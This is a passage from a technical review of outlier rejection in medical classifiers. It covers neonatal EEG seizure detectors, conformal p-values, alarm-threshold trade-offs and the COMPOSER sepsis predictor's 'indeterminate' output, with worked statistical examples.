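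It makes sense to tune the settings together because they affect one another. For example, a stricter distance limit does less harm if the collar fills in a rejected epoch at the edge of a seizure. *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform with Embedded XGBoost* recommends joint tuning for similar reasons. Its seizure detector has a high alarm threshold, smooths its output over two windows and uses three windows to confirm a seizure. The detector raised only 0.31 false alarms a day, but this combination of settings makes it slower and less sensitive to short seizures.

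"Agreement with experts" can mean several things, and the choice of measure affects which limit wins. The Helsinki group used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of epochs on which the system and the experts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks a seizure. In the example with 200 seizures, rejection raises κ from 0.56 to 0.62, so a developer who maximises κ would turn the outlier detector on.

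The F2 score would lead to the opposite decision. It is

F2 = 5 × detections / (5 × detections + 4 × misses + false alarms),

so it gives extra weight to misses. In the same example it falls from 0.69 to 0.68.

The two measures disagree because they weigh lost detections against false alarms differently. With 160 detections and 196 false alarms before rejection, κ improves if rejection removes more than about 2.4 false alarms per lost detection, while F2 improves only above about 6.2. The actual figure was 4.9, so κ improved and F2 fell. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, used F2 to choose which training cases new patients are compared with, because they considered a missed case of sepsis much worse than a false alarm. A developer who thinks a missed seizure is ten times as bad as a false alarm shouldn't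 tune for κ without checking how many detections are lost.

Joint tuning also requires recordings similar to those the system will be used on. The Helsinki group tuned their limits on short recordings, although they expected the long four-electrode recordings to differ in quality. A limit that works best on the short recordings might be too loose for three days of intensive-care EEG, or so strict that it rejects much of a recovering baby's normal sleep.

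### Requiring a minimum sensitivity

A developer can also start by capping the error that matters most. If the system must detect at least 75% of seizure epochs and the classifier alone detects 80%, rejection may remove at most 1 in 16 correct detections, or 10 of the 160 in the example. The developer then picks the strictest limit that removes no more than that.

Boyer, Burns and Whyne (2023), in *Evaluation of at-home physiotherapy*, set such a limit for a smartwatch system that checks whether patients do their shoulder exercises at home. The system divides the watch's movement recording into ten-second windows and compares each one with the patient's latest supervised session in the clinic. If a window's mean distance to its three nearest neighbours is above the limit, the system treats it as something other than exercise. The researchers wanted to avoid missing exercise that patients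 had done, so they set the limit to give a sensitivity of at least 0.90, meaning that the system would recognise at least 90% of real exercise.

At home, sensitivity was only about 0.73 with hand-designed features and 0.75 to 0.80 with features from a neural network. The system also mistook a lot of other movement for exercise, with a specificity of 0.70 for the hand-designed features and about 0.5 for the network's. The exact figures are uncertain because the home test had only 25 recordings from five patients, labelled by eye by one person. The shortfall probably arose because the researchers had set the limit using supervised exercises, and some patients moved quite differently at home.

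One patient's results also show that changing the limit isn't always the right fix. The system labelled much of a five-hour recording as exercise, although it contained very little movement. The comparison set included press-ups against a wall, which hardly move the wrist, so sitting still looked familiar. Removing the press-ups raised specificity on that recording from 0.45 to 0.99, but the patient's overall sensitivity fell from 0.40 to 0.33, probably because the system could no longer recognise press-ups.

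### One limit or several

All three methods usually produce a single limit for all inputs. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018) point out in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* that a single cost-based limit assumes that the costs are known and constant and that a given score means the same thing throughout the feature space. They divided that space into regions and gave each its own limit, which helped simple classifiers more than flexible ones.

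Limits could also vary with time. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* analysed 2,876 alarms from a night-time seizure detector used by 65 children. The hours between 6 and 9 in the morning made up 21% of the period studied but had 30% of the false alarms, probably because children were waking up. The researchers suggest exploring limits that depend on the time or on whether the child is awake. But each extra limit needs its own data, and a newborn unit may have few labelled seizures for any one hour or sleep state.

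### The conformal p-value

A distance of 1.6 means little to a doctor. A conformal p-value converts it into a statement about how unusual the input is. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the formula

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1),

where the calibration scores come from n familiar examples that the developer kept out of the training data. The system rejects the input if p is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

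Suppose nine calibration epochs have distances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2. If a new epoch has a distance of 1.6, two of the nine are at least that far away, so p = (1 + 2) / 10 = 0.3 and the epoch is not unusual. If the new distance is 4.1, none of the nine is as far away, so p = 1/10 = 0.1. That is the smallest value possible with nine calibration epochs, so a system that rejects epochs when p is 0.05 or less would never reject anything. It needs at least 19 calibration epochs to be able to reject one.

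The formula works because a new epoch from the same source as the nine is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of being the most distant. In general, a system that rejects at level α wrongly rejects at most a share α of familiar inputs. This holds for any outlier score, as long as the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

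The guarantee covers only false rejections. A random score would satisfy it, rejecting about 5% of familiar inputs and about 5% of outliers. The guarantee also doesn't imply that the classifier labels accepted inputs correctly. For example, an ambiguous burst of rhythmic activity can have a p-value of 0.6 and still get the wrong label.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, whereas a hospital has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the real rate of false rejections can vary. With 100 calibration examples and a level of 10%, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that the system will reject more than 15% of familiar inputs. With 1,600 examples, a rate above 12% is very unlikely. The paper also offers a correction that gives developers more certainty but makes the system catch fewer outliers. With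 1,000 calibration examples, for instance, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the guarantee then holds for at least 90% of calibration sets.

Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that dependence between successive measurements, such as EEG epochs from the same baby, breaks the exchangeability assumption. Thousands of epochs from a few dozen babies may therefore provide much less information than the same number of independent epochs. Taking one random epoch from each baby would avoid the problem, but even with all 79 babies in the Helsinki training set used for calibration, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/80.

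If the new data differ from the calibration data, the guarantee no longer applies. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) tested this kind of score on photographs of manufactured products, using four calibration scores at a time. When the researchers added noise to one collection, the test rejected 34% of normal images at a level that should have rejected at most 20%. Results on a second collection stayed within the expected rate. If a hospital changed its electrodes, false rejections could rise in a similar way, and with a negative default, the rise might go unnoticed.

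A p-value can also protect the rare class if the developer calculates one against familiar seizures and another against familiar non-seizures, and rejects an epoch only when both are below 0.05. On average, the system will then reject at most 5% of familiar seizures, even if seizures are rare. The sepsis predictor's two reference sets follow the same idea. But splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each calculation. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) reports good results with about 600 calibration images per class and very poor ones on two smaller collections, and suggests that coarse p-values were the cause. If a developer had only 39 babies with seizures, held out 15 of them and used one epoch from each, the seizure p-value could never fall below 1/16, or about 0.06, so the system would never reject anything at the 0.05 level.

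Even when the guarantee holds, false rejections accumulate over the 225 epochs in an hour. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a standard alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of rejected inputs that are familiar. It sorts the m p-values in a batch from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times α/m, and rejects that input and all those before it. If an hour of EEG contained a single outlier, its p-value would have to be below about 0.05/225, which requires around 4,500 calibration examples. A bedside alarm also can't wait an hour for the batch to fill. Some versions decide on each input as it arrives, but they reject less readily.

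### Why a negative default caps sensitivity

A hospital whose detector raises too few alarms can usually lower the alarm threshold, but this doesn't recover seizures that were rejected as outliers. The threshold applies to the classifier's score, which the system discards for every rejected epoch. If the outlier detector rejects 20 of the 200 seizure epochs, sensitivity can't exceed 90%, even if the threshold is so low that every accepted epoch sets off an alarm.

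The cap also lowers the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Suppose the classifier has an AUROC of 0.96 on the accepted epochs, and the outlier detector rejects 10% of seizure epochs and 5% of the others. If all rejected epochs get the lowest possible score, a rejected seizure ranks below every accepted non-seizure epoch. The AUROC for the whole system is then

0.90 × (0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05) + 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.87.

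Most of this drop comes from losing very sensitive settings that the hospital may never have wanted, so the system isn't necessarily worse at the threshold the hospital uses. But a hospital that wanted 95% sensitivity could no longer get it.

In the Helsinki detector, the cap is less strict than this suggests, because averaging, the collar and the other channels can make up for a rejected epoch. The cap is strictest for short seizures on a single channel. A system that refers rejected inputs to a clinician has no fixed cap, because the clinician can still find the seizure.

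It is safer to start with a loose outlier limit and tighten it only if the remaining false alarms justify the loss. A hospital can usually correct a badly chosen alarm threshold, but may be unable to change an outlier limit that the manufacturer built in.

### When a rejection is only a delay

When a system measures the same patient repeatedly, rejecting one input and accepting the next delays the alarm rather than preventing it. A seizure in the new Helsinki recordings typically lasted 96 seconds, or six 16-second epochs. Rejecting the first epoch might delay the alarm by 16 seconds, but a 20-second seizure could be missed altogether.

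Shashikumar and colleagues' sepsis predictor recalculates each patient's risk every hour. In six groups of patients from two hospitals, it rejected 6.5% to 13.9% of the hourly inputs that counted as septic. But it rejected every such input for a median of only 1.1% of septic patients. The potential harm therefore looks much larger when counted by the hour than by the patient.

Still, 1.1% is more than chance alone would produce in patients with several inputs. Patients had four to nine septic inputs on average, depending on the group. If each input had an independent 10% chance of rejection, only one in 10,000 patients with four inputs would lose all of them. Some patients probably had only one or two inputs, which would explain part of the difference. The rest is probably because the causes of rejection persist. A patient missing many blood tests at 2 p.m. is likely to be missing many at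 3 p.m. too.

A delay matters more when the warning would have given doctors less time. In one of the hospitals, the predictor's alarms came a median of 12.2 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics in intensive care, but only 2.1 hours before in the emergency department. A one-hour delay would shorten that lead time by about 8% in intensive care and by nearly half in the emergency department.

Rules that require several positive results in a row can lengthen the delay. Suppose a device needs three consecutive positive windows and treats a rejected window as negative. If it rejects the third window of a seizure, the count starts again and the alarm comes three windows late. Pausing the count during a rejected window would reduce the delay to one window. Neither rule helps if an electrode stays off for three hours, because the system rejects every window until somebody reattaches the electrode.

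## What rejection did in a newborn seizure detector

Tapani and colleagues ran the Helsinki detector with and without outlier rejection on the same babies. With rejection, the detector raised 14% fewer false alarms but also detected 9% fewer seizures.

### Where rejection happens

The detector scores each epoch on each channel, discards the scores of outliers and bad electrodes, and smooths the rest over time. It then compares the highest value across the channels with the alarm threshold and extends each detected seizure by the collar.

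Rejection comes before smoothing, so its effect depends on how the average treats a rejected epoch. Suppose three epochs of a seizure score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the alarm threshold is 0.6, and the system rejects the middle epoch. If the rejected epoch counts as zero, the average is 0.53 and the alarm does not sound. If the system leaves it out, the average is 0.8 and the alarm sounds. Tapani and colleagues write that they eliminate outliers and label them "no seizure", which could mean either, so anyone rebuilding the detector would have to choose.

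### The two groups of babies

The 19-electrode recordings of the 79 training babies had a median length of 74 minutes and gave 20,373 seizure epochs and 458,796 non-seizure epochs. The four-electrode recordings of the 28 validation babies had a median length of 77.8 hours and totalled almost 87 days. Two experts independently marked the seizures in the validation recordings, and they agreed on seizures in 24 of the babies.

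Both groups came from the same intensive care unit, which used the same model of EEG monitor throughout. Validation therefore tested the detector on a different kind of recording and a different mix of patients, but not on data from another hospital.

### Results with and without rejection

The comparison used only the training babies. Tapani and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which means they split the data into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. They calculated some measures for each baby and took the median. For others they pooled the recordings, joining them end to end and treating them as one. The last column shows which changes they found statistically significant.

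| Measure | Without rejection | With rejection | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (median baby) | 82.3% | 78.4% | No |
| Specificity (median baby) | 99.3% | 99.6% | Yes |
| AUROC (median baby) | 0.992 | 0.986 | Yes |
| AUROC (pooled) | 0.956 | 0.955 | No |
| Seizures detected (pooled) | 75.0% | 68.5% | No |
| False alarms per hour (pooled) | 2.29 | 1.97 | Yes |
| Cohen's kappa (pooled) | 0.668 | 0.672 | Yes |

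The researchers' main measure for this comparison was kappa, which is agreement with the experts corrected for chance. They conclude from it that rejection significantly improved agreement. That is correct, but kappa rose by only 0.004.

The losses look larger than the gains. Three of the four losses weren't statistically significant, but they could still be real. Only the 39 babies with seizures contribute to sensitivity, while all 79 contribute to specificity, so a loss of detections is harder to confirm than a fall in false alarms. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 85% for the share of seizures detected without rejection.

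### Was the exchange worth it?

The percentages are easier to judge as counts. The training recordings contain 460 seizures that the experts agreed on, and Hogan and colleagues, who later used the same recordings, give their total length as 112 hours. That works out at roughly these figures:

| | Without rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures detected | 345 | 315 |
| Seizures missed | 115 | 145 |
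| False alarms | 256 | 220 |

Rejection removed about 36 false alarms and lost about 30 seizures, or 1.2 false alarms per lost seizure. Discarding alarms at random would have removed about 0.7 per lost seizure, so the outlier detector did only slightly better than chance. If a missed seizure is ten times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier examples, rejection raises the weighted error total from 1,406 to 1,670.

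The harm from rejection may be smaller than it appears. The true loss could be fewer than 30 seizures. The lost seizures may also have been mostly short, since sensitivity, which counts seizure time, fell by less than the share of seizures detected. And missing a seizure is less serious in a baby who has twenty others than in a baby who has only one. But even if only 10 of the 30 losses were real, rejection would have avoided 3.6 false alarms per seizure lost, which is still hard to justify if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

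The AUROC figures don't support rejection either. The pooled value hardly changed, so rejection didn't improve the detector's overall ability to separate seizures from everything else. But detectors with similar AUROCs can differ in ways that matter on a ward. Hogan and colleagues compared a small and a large neural network whose AUROCs on the Helsinki babies were 0.980 and 0.982, and the large one raised about a tenth as many false alarms per hour.

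### Tuning and testing on the same babies

The small rise in kappa is weaker evidence than its statistical significance suggests, because Tapani and colleagues measured it on the same babies they had used to tune the settings for the best agreement with the experts. Cross-validation kept each test baby out of the SVM's training, but the paper describes the limits as tuned on all the training data.

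A search like this can always turn rejection off by choosing limits too loose to reject anything, and it should have done so if rejection lowered kappa. Kappa on the tuning data was therefore very unlikely to fall, and a rise of 0.004 is about the smallest one would expect.

The alarm threshold was also tuned, and the paper doesn't say whether the detector without rejection used the same one. If the thresholds differed, some of the fall in detections and false alarms may be due to that difference rather than to rejection.

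The researchers could have settled this by testing the detector with and without rejection on the 28 new babies, but they tested it only with rejection. They added rejection partly because they expected the babies' long four-electrode recordings to differ from the training data, but there is no direct evidence that it helped on those recordings.

### Results on the new babies

With rejection on, the detector found 76.1% of the seizures in the new recordings, raised 0.36 false alarms per hour, and had a kappa of 0.729. The false alarm rate was less than a fifth of the rate on the training babies, which could make rejection look successful.

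One simpler explanation is that the new recordings had only three channels. The alarm sounds if any channel exceeds the threshold, so there were fewer chances for a false alarm. Another is that seizures were much rarer, at about 0.65 per hour compared with 4.1 in the training recordings. The pooled figures imply about 740 false alarms and 1,040 detected seizures in the new recordings, or 7 false alarms for every 10 detected seizures, the same ratio as in the training recordings. If rejection removed the same shares of false alarms and detections as before, it would again have removed about 1.2 false alarms for each seizure detection it removed.

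The detector's median sensitivity fell significantly, from 78.4% on the training babies to 60.5% on new babies, so Tapani and colleagues are generous in concluding that it generalises. They base this on the median AUROC, which was not significantly lower on the new babies (0.960, against 0.986), but a comparison of 39 babies with 24 can easily miss a real difference. The classifier may have been worse at recognising seizures after a stroke, or the outlier detector may have rejected more of them because they were unfamiliar. We can't tell which without a run that had rejection switched off.

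The detector also broke seizures into pieces. It marked 2,313 seizures, while the experts agreed on 1,362, and most of the extra ones were repeat detections within a single seizure. Its detections typically lasted 44 seconds, compared with 96 for the real seizures. In a typical baby, it found 28 minutes of seizure and the experts found 42. Rejecting epochs in the middle of a seizure could produce this pattern, but so could a classifier score that drifts above and below the threshold.

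The detector agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. Kappa was 0.79 between the two experts, and 0.59 and 0.70 between the detector and each expert. The detector raised at least one false alarm for each of the four babies without agreed seizures, which is not surprising in recordings that last for days.

The detector did better on coarser measures. Tapani and colleagues tested whether it could find periods with enough seizure activity to meet a common threshold for treatment. It found 151 of 181, but 103 of the 254 periods it flagged (41%) didn't meet the threshold. It also identified 11 of the 13 babies with more than 45 minutes of seizure in total, and it never put a baby with less into that group. A doctor could use it to see which babies were having a lot of seizures, even if many individual alarms were wrong.

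### More false alarms in the second half

The median false alarm rate rose from 0.13 per hour in the first half of a recording to 0.20 in the second. The rise was steeper among the worst-affected babies, and a quarter of the babies had more than 0.42 false alarms per hour in the second half, or about ten a day.

The researchers attribute this to the babies' recovery. In one example, sleep-wake cycles appeared after about 50 hours, bringing normal patterns that were scarce in the short training recordings. An outlier detector is supposed to catch unfamiliar patterns like these, yet false alarms still increased.

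A likely reason is that the patterns were rare in the training data but not outside its range. For example, a typical new seizure-free epoch scored well above the training median on the measure of signal energy mentioned earlier, but at least a quarter of the seizure-free training epochs scored even higher. The new recordings had many more epochs of a kind that was less common in the training data. A distance check assesses each epoch separately, so it can't detect that a moderately unusual kind of epoch has become common.

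Some sleep patterns also resemble seizures. Tapani and colleagues saw repetitive activity in the false alarms, of the kind that usually goes with a seizure. Mathieson and colleagues found the same problem with an early version of ANSeR, the Irish-led detector. In some babies, the EEG became highly rhythmic in the phase between active and quiet sleep, and the detector's output peaked during those phases. In feature space, an epoch like this may be closer to the training seizures than to anything else. A limit strict enough to reject it would probably reject real seizures too.

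The sleep explanation is plausible but untested. Electrodes also deteriorate over several days, and Hogan and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect every channel to stay clean throughout a long intensive care recording. The repetitive look of the false alarms fits sleep better than a loose electrode, but breathing and pulse artefacts are repetitive too. Rejection may also have removed many false alarms in the second half, which would have had even more without it.

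### Retraining with ten of the new babies

If the classifier goes wrong because it was trained on too little normal sleep, the obvious remedy is to train it on more. Tapani and colleagues added data from ten of the 28 new babies to the training set and tested the retrained detector on the other 18.

To target the false alarms, they took the new seizure-free epochs only from the second half of each recording, where most of them occurred. They also used only every second example from both the old and the new data. This kept the training set at about its original size, so any improvement would come from more varied examples rather than from more examples.

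| Measure on the other 18 babies | Before retraining | After retraining | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (median baby) | 51.9% | 64.8% | Yes |
| Specificity (median baby) | 99.8% | 99.7% | Yes |
| AUROC (median baby) | 0.965 | 0.976 | Yes |
| Seizures detected (pooled) | 67.9% | 72.9% | No |
| False alarms per hour (pooled) | 0.41 | 0.33 | No |
| Cohen's kappa (pooled) | 0.722 | 0.735 | No |

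Unlike rejection, retraining seems to have reduced false alarms without missing more seizures. The pooled false-alarm rate fell by about 20%, and the share of seizures detected rose. Neither change was significant, and specificity fell slightly, so the effect on false alarms is uncertain. The improvement in sensitivity is more convincing. On the original 79 babies, the retrained detector performed about as well as before, with slightly lower specificity.

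The paper's main claim about retraining is that it made the detector "non-inferior" to a human expert. The test compares how well the detector agrees with an expert to how well the experts agree with each other, and the detector passes if the confidence interval for the difference in kappa includes zero. Retraining reduced the difference from 0.084 (interval 0.003 to 0.226) to 0.077 (interval −0.002 to 0.232), and this change of 0.007 took the detector from failing to passing. The test is also easier to pass with fewer babies, because small studies have wide intervals.

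Tapani and colleagues describe retraining the SVM but don't say whether they also updated the outlier detector. If the nearest-neighbour search still used only the old examples, the system could keep rejecting patterns that the classifier had since learned to recognise.

Retraining also needs labelled recordings. Ten typical recordings from this group total more than a month of EEG, and an expert has to mark at least part of it. An outlier detector needs no new labels, which is its main advantage for a hospital just starting to use the system.

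### Raising the alarm threshold

A hospital can also reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, which requires no outlier detector or new data. To measure the drawbacks of doing this, Mathieson and colleagues tested their detector on 4,060 hours of EEG from 70 babies at two hospitals. Half of the babies had seizures, and none had contributed training data.

| Alarm threshold | Seizures detected | False alarms per hour |
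|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85% | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 75.0% | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 52.6% | 0.04 |

Each step up in the threshold removed about two thirds of the false alarms and lost between 12% and 18% of the detections. Rejection in the Helsinki detector removed 14% of the false alarms and lost 9% of the detections. Raising the threshold was therefore several times as effective as rejection per detection lost.

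This comparison isn't fair, because the detectors, the babies and the methods of counting all differed. A fairer test would be to switch off rejection in the Helsinki detector, raise its threshold until it found 68.5% of the seizures, and count the remaining false alarms. If there were fewer than 1.97 per hour, rejection would have been worse than raising the threshold. Tapani and colleagues don't report this test, but it would need no new data.

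The threshold is also easy to change. Mathieson and colleagues suggest that staff could make the detector less sensitive for a baby whose recording has a lot of artefact. They found that a threshold of 0.4 gave the best count of seizures, but 0.8 was best for separating babies with seizures from babies without. At 0.8, the detector correctly identified 30 of the 35 babies with seizures and 31 of the 35 without.

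Raising the threshold removes the lowest-scoring alarms first, so it works poorly against a loose electrode, whose signal can get a very high score from the classifier. No sensible threshold would stop an alarm with a score of 0.999, but an amplitude limit might. Rejection is therefore most useful for gross faults that produce high scores. A developer could set loose limits to catch only those faults and use the threshold for the rest.

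### Adapting to each baby

Temko and colleagues chose another approach for the detector that became ANSeR. In 2013 they added a step that models each baby's background EEG to reduce false alarms from long-lasting artefacts.

The idea is to compare the signal with what is normal for that baby. Suppose a breathing artefact keeps the seizure probability near 0.6 for hours, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. A fixed threshold would keep the alarm on for hours, but a detector that used 0.6 as this baby's baseline would stay silent until the probability rose clearly above it. A check against fixed training data can't adjust to the individual baby, and it would miss the artefact if it resembled the seizures in that data.

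According to Mathieson and colleagues, the adaptation improved performance in a test on 38 babies. In a further 51 babies, with 2,540 hours of EEG, the adapted detector found 71% of seizures with 0.25 false alarms per hour. But the two babies mentioned earlier still had high false alarm rates from breathing and pulse artefacts, even though Mathieson and colleagues tested them with the adapted detector.

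Adaptation that works too quickly could also hide real seizures, because a very long seizure may become the new normal level. This is a realistic worry, since one baby in the 70-baby test had seizures averaging 37 minutes.

### Ignoring very short detections

Tapani and colleagues mention an even simpler option, requiring a seizure to last at least 30 seconds instead of 10. Experts often disagree about shorter seizures, so missing them matters less. Three quarters of the agreed seizures in the new recordings lasted 55 seconds or more, while a quarter of the detector's own detections lasted 32 seconds or less.

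However, the detector breaks long seizures into pieces, so some of the short detections are parts of real seizures. A developer would need to join neighbouring detections before removing the short ones.

### Newer detectors

The Helsinki method is still in use, but not always with outlier rejection. Daly and colleagues describe the public version of the SVM from 2019, which has 21 features and therefore lacks the maximum amplitude feature that Tapani and colleagues added for their amplitude limit.

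SDApy, a free Python version of the Helsinki method, appeared in December 2025. *Validation of an automated seizure detection procedure for multi channel neonatal EEG* describes a test on nine-electrode recordings from 23 babies. The paper's flowchart shows no step that rejects outliers. After the SVM produces its scores, the detector takes the highest value across channels, takes a median over three epochs, applies a threshold, and removes detections shorter than 10 seconds.

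The smoothing may not make up for the lack of rejection. SDApy uses 32-second windows that start every 4 seconds, so one burst of artefact can fall within eight windows in a row. A median over three epochs removes an isolated high score but not a run of eight. In the test, SDApy still agreed strongly with the experts for most babies, so it can evidently work without rejection, at least on recordings like those.

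Most newer detectors use neural networks and much more training data. Hogan and colleagues trained theirs on 6,487 hours of EEG from 202 babies, in which experts had marked seizures on each channel separately. They then tested it on two groups of babies not used in training, including the 79 Helsinki babies. Its kappa on the Helsinki group was 0.761, compared with 0.672 for the Helsinki SVM with rejection, which had the advantage of training on other babies from the same group. The improvement of about 0.09 is more than twenty times the 0.004 that rejection added.

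The choice of babies used for training may be part of the reason. More than a third were healthy newborns from an ordinary postnatal ward, whereas the Helsinki set had no healthy babies. The network had therefore probably seen far more normal sleep, which seems to have caused trouble in the second half of the Helsinki recordings. Hogan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that adding more babies and more hours improved performance substantially.

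Hogan and colleagues described the network's performance as expert-level on both test groups in the version of the study they published in 2025. As with the retrained SVM, this means the difference from human experts was not statistically significant. When the network replaced an expert, kappa fell by 0.094 in one group and 0.082 in the other, and both confidence intervals barely included zero. The network is much better than earlier detectors, but it may be slightly worse than an expert.

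More data doesn't remove the need to check for unfamiliar inputs. A network can be just as overconfident as an SVM about a signal unlike any in its training data, and even data from 202 babies won't cover every rare disorder. *Neonatal Seizure Detection Based on Spatiotemporal Feature Decoupling and Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2026) uses a method that trains a network to find features that look the same whichever source the data came from. This could help a detector work in a new hospital, but it could also make an outlier check on those features less useful, since the network has been trained to ignore some of the differences the check is meant to detect.

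One newborn EEG system from 2026 does include an outlier detector, although it doesn't look for seizures. Hermans, Dereymaeker and colleagues (2026), in *Toward automated neonatal EEG analysis*, describe NeoNaid, which estimates the maturity of a baby's brain and identifies sleep stages. It checks every 30-second segment in three ways:

- An artefact detector flags the segment if more than half of it is noise.
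- An isolation forest looks for unfamiliar inputs using nine features of the signal's frequencies. It splits the data at random again and again, and flags inputs that take few splits to separate from the rest.
- A third check flags segments for which the network gives low weight to every channel, which suggests that it is uncertain.

Hermans and colleagues tested NeoNaid with and without these checks in Leuven, where they developed it, and in Oxford, which used different equipment. When estimating brain maturity, the system rejected a median of 21.5% of each recording in Leuven and 16.1% in Oxford. The typical error hardly changed, because the system takes the median over all segments, and a few bad segments don't affect the median much. But the checks reduced the number of extreme errors and slightly improved the sleep results.

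Noise was the most common reason for flagging a segment. The artefact detector flagged 19% to 23% of segments, the uncertainty check 2% to 7%, and the isolation forest 1% to 4%. If the same is true of seizure detection, a developer might gain more from a good artefact detector than from a general distance check. But the babies in this study had no major neurological problems, so there were few rare brain patterns to find. NeoNaid also rescales each recording by its own typical amplitude, which would hide an amplitude that was abnormally high throughout the recording.

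Leaving out a fifth of a recording does little harm when the result is a single estimate of brain maturity, but it is riskier in seizure detection because a seizure may occur in the part left out.

### Effect on care

Better agreement with experts doesn't necessarily lead to better care. The ANSeR trial is the best test of this so far, although it tested a complete detector, so it can't show what any one component contributed. Pavel and colleagues randomly assigned 264 newborns to EEG monitoring with or without the algorithm and analysed 258 of them. Staff who had the algorithm recognised more of the hours that contained seizures.

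Staff who had the algorithm were no better at recognising which babies had seizures. They identified 26 of the 32 babies who had them (81%), while staff without it identified 34 of 38 (89%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the babies whom staff believed to have seizures, 37% in the algorithm group had none on EEG, compared with 23% in the other group. This difference could also be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the algorithm helped staff rule seizures out, even at the cautious threshold of 0.5.

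The gain in recognised hours was 21 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4 to 37. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 25. They suggest that the benefit might be greater in hospitals with less experience of newborn EEG. The trial compared seizure recognition, the amount of seizure activity and drug use, but not how the children developed later.

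## Answering "indeterminate": sepsis alerts and cancer slides

The Helsinki detector gives a rejected epoch the same label as a normal one. Other systems give no answer for a rejected input. COMPOSER, Shashikumar and colleagues' sepsis predictor, labels the input "indeterminate". TRUECAM, a newer system for lung cancer slides, leaves the slide to a pathologist.

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and it accounts for about one in three hospital deaths. Treatment works better when it starts early, so COMPOSER is designed to warn staff 4 to 48 hours before they would otherwise suspect sepsis.

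### How COMPOSER checks a patient

COMPOSER repeats these steps every hour for each patient:

1. Gather 34 vital signs and laboratory results, plus 6 other facts such as age and time in hospital. If there is no new result, reuse the last one. If there has never been one, use the training average.
2. Give older results less weight.
3. Condense everything into 40 numbers with an encoder, which is a small neural network.
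4. Compare those 40 numbers with two reference sets of hourly records from the training data, one septic and one non-septic.
5. Calculate a p-value for each set. If both are 0.05 or lower, report "indeterminate" and stop.
6. Otherwise, use another small network to calculate a risk of sepsis between 0 and 1, and raise an alarm if it is above a threshold.

The weight in step 2 is

weight = 2 × [1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × hours / 24))],

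where "hours" is the time since the last measurement and the network learns a separate α for each variable. With α = 1, a fresh result keeps its full weight, a day-old result keeps 54% and a three-day-old result 9%. This lets the network take account of a result's age without using the frequency of testing as a shortcut. Doctors test patients more often when they are worried about them, but habits differ between hospitals, so a network that relied on this might not work elsewhere.

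### Similarity to a whole set

COMPOSER measures similarity with the cosine,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It adds up the new patient's similarity to every member of a reference set, and calculates the same total for each member. The p-value is then

p = (number of members whose total is no higher than the new patient's) / (size of the set).

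This is close to the conformal p-value described earlier, except that it can be zero.

A nearest-neighbour check tests whether a few training examples are similar to the input, while COMPOSER's check tests whether the input is typical of the whole set. The two can give different results. Suppose the septic set has 100 members. Ninety-six have a common pattern, and their vectors all point in one direction. The other four have a rare infection, and their vectors are at right angles to the rest. A new patient has exactly the same pattern as those four.

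The new patient's total is 96 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4. Each of the four similar members also has a total of 4 (3 from one another and 1 from the new patient), and each of the other 96 has a total of 95. Only those four of the 100 members have a total no higher than the new patient's, so p = 0.04 and the patient fails the check against this set. If the patient fails against the non-septic set too, the answer is "indeterminate". A nearest-neighbour check with k = 4 would have found four perfect matches and accepted the patient.

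The opposite mistake is also possible. If half the set points in one direction and half at right angles to it, a patient exactly in between has a similarity of 0.71 to every member, for a total of 71, while each member's total is only about 50. The new patient therefore gets a p-value of 1, although nobody in the set resembles them closely. The total similarity to a set depends only on the set's average direction, so this check has the same weakness as fitting a single Gaussian to two clusters. Using separate septic and non-septic sets helps, but the same problem can occur within the septic set because sepsis can take several forms.

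### Who is in the reference sets

The researchers selected patients for the reference sets using cut-offs for how much data could be missing and how wrong the network's risk score could be, looking for the combination with the best F2 score. The sets therefore favour patients with fairly complete records whom the network classified well, and are not random samples of past patients. COMPOSER may reject a patient whose record has many gaps even if the hospital sees such patients every day.

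The rejection rates support this. With randomly chosen reference sets, COMPOSER should have rejected at most about 5% of familiar hours. It rejected at least 14% of hours in every group of patients, including one from the hospital that supplied the training data. So "indeterminate" often means the record is unlike the ones COMPOSER handles well, which is a broader category than unfamiliar patients.

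### Which hours COMPOSER rejected

The study covered 515,720 patients in the intensive care units and emergency departments of UC San Diego Health and Emory University Hospital. The researchers trained COMPOSER on 80% of the main San Diego group and tested it on the other 20%, later San Diego patients, and the Emory patients.

| Share of hours labelled "indeterminate" | Non-septic hours | Septic hours |
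|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (three groups) | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments (three groups) | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |
| All groups | about 20% | about 8% |

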